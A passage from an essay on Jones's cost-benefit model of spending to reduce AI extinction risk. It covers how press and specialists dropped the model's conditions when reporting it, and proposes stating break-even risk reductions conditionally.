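Publishing the formula solves much of this problem, because readers can then add their own rows. It does not help with assumptions that every row shares. Each of Jones's rows counts extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and each seems to undercount the cost of spending. Comparing all 10 million runs would reveal neither, because the runs change the parameters but not the formula.

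### Who reads the rows

Few decision-makers will read the table. Jones's January 2025 draft described spending at least 1% of GDP as "optimal" in most of the scenarios considered. By March he had changed this to a more careful claim, that such spending "can be justified". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, still reported that optimal spending should be at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and mentioned only much later that a third of the runs had no spending. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, stated that the spending was justified in "almost every scenario", although it was justified in only 65% of them.

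Specialists also omit the conditions. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, wrote that Jones had demonstrated we ought to be willing to pay $100 billion.

Betz considers the worry that careful advice might lead to worse decisions or that politicians might ignore it. He replies that people who raise this worry offer no detailed evidence, and that such harm would be a separate objection to value-free advice and wouldn't show that it is impossible. The reports on Jones are evidence that readers drop the conditions on his results, but not that anyone decided badly because of it. Still, as Douglas would say, an economist who can foresee which sentence people will repeat has some responsibility for choosing it.

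She could choose a sentence that people are likely to repeat with its condition included. For example, if a life is worth $10 million, then $1 billion of American money is worth spending on AI safety if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. At Chevalier's value of $0.75 million, the money would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 255,000. Neither statement requires an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Both count only the deaths of 340 million Americans as the loss from extinction, but a reader who objects to that can see which number to change.
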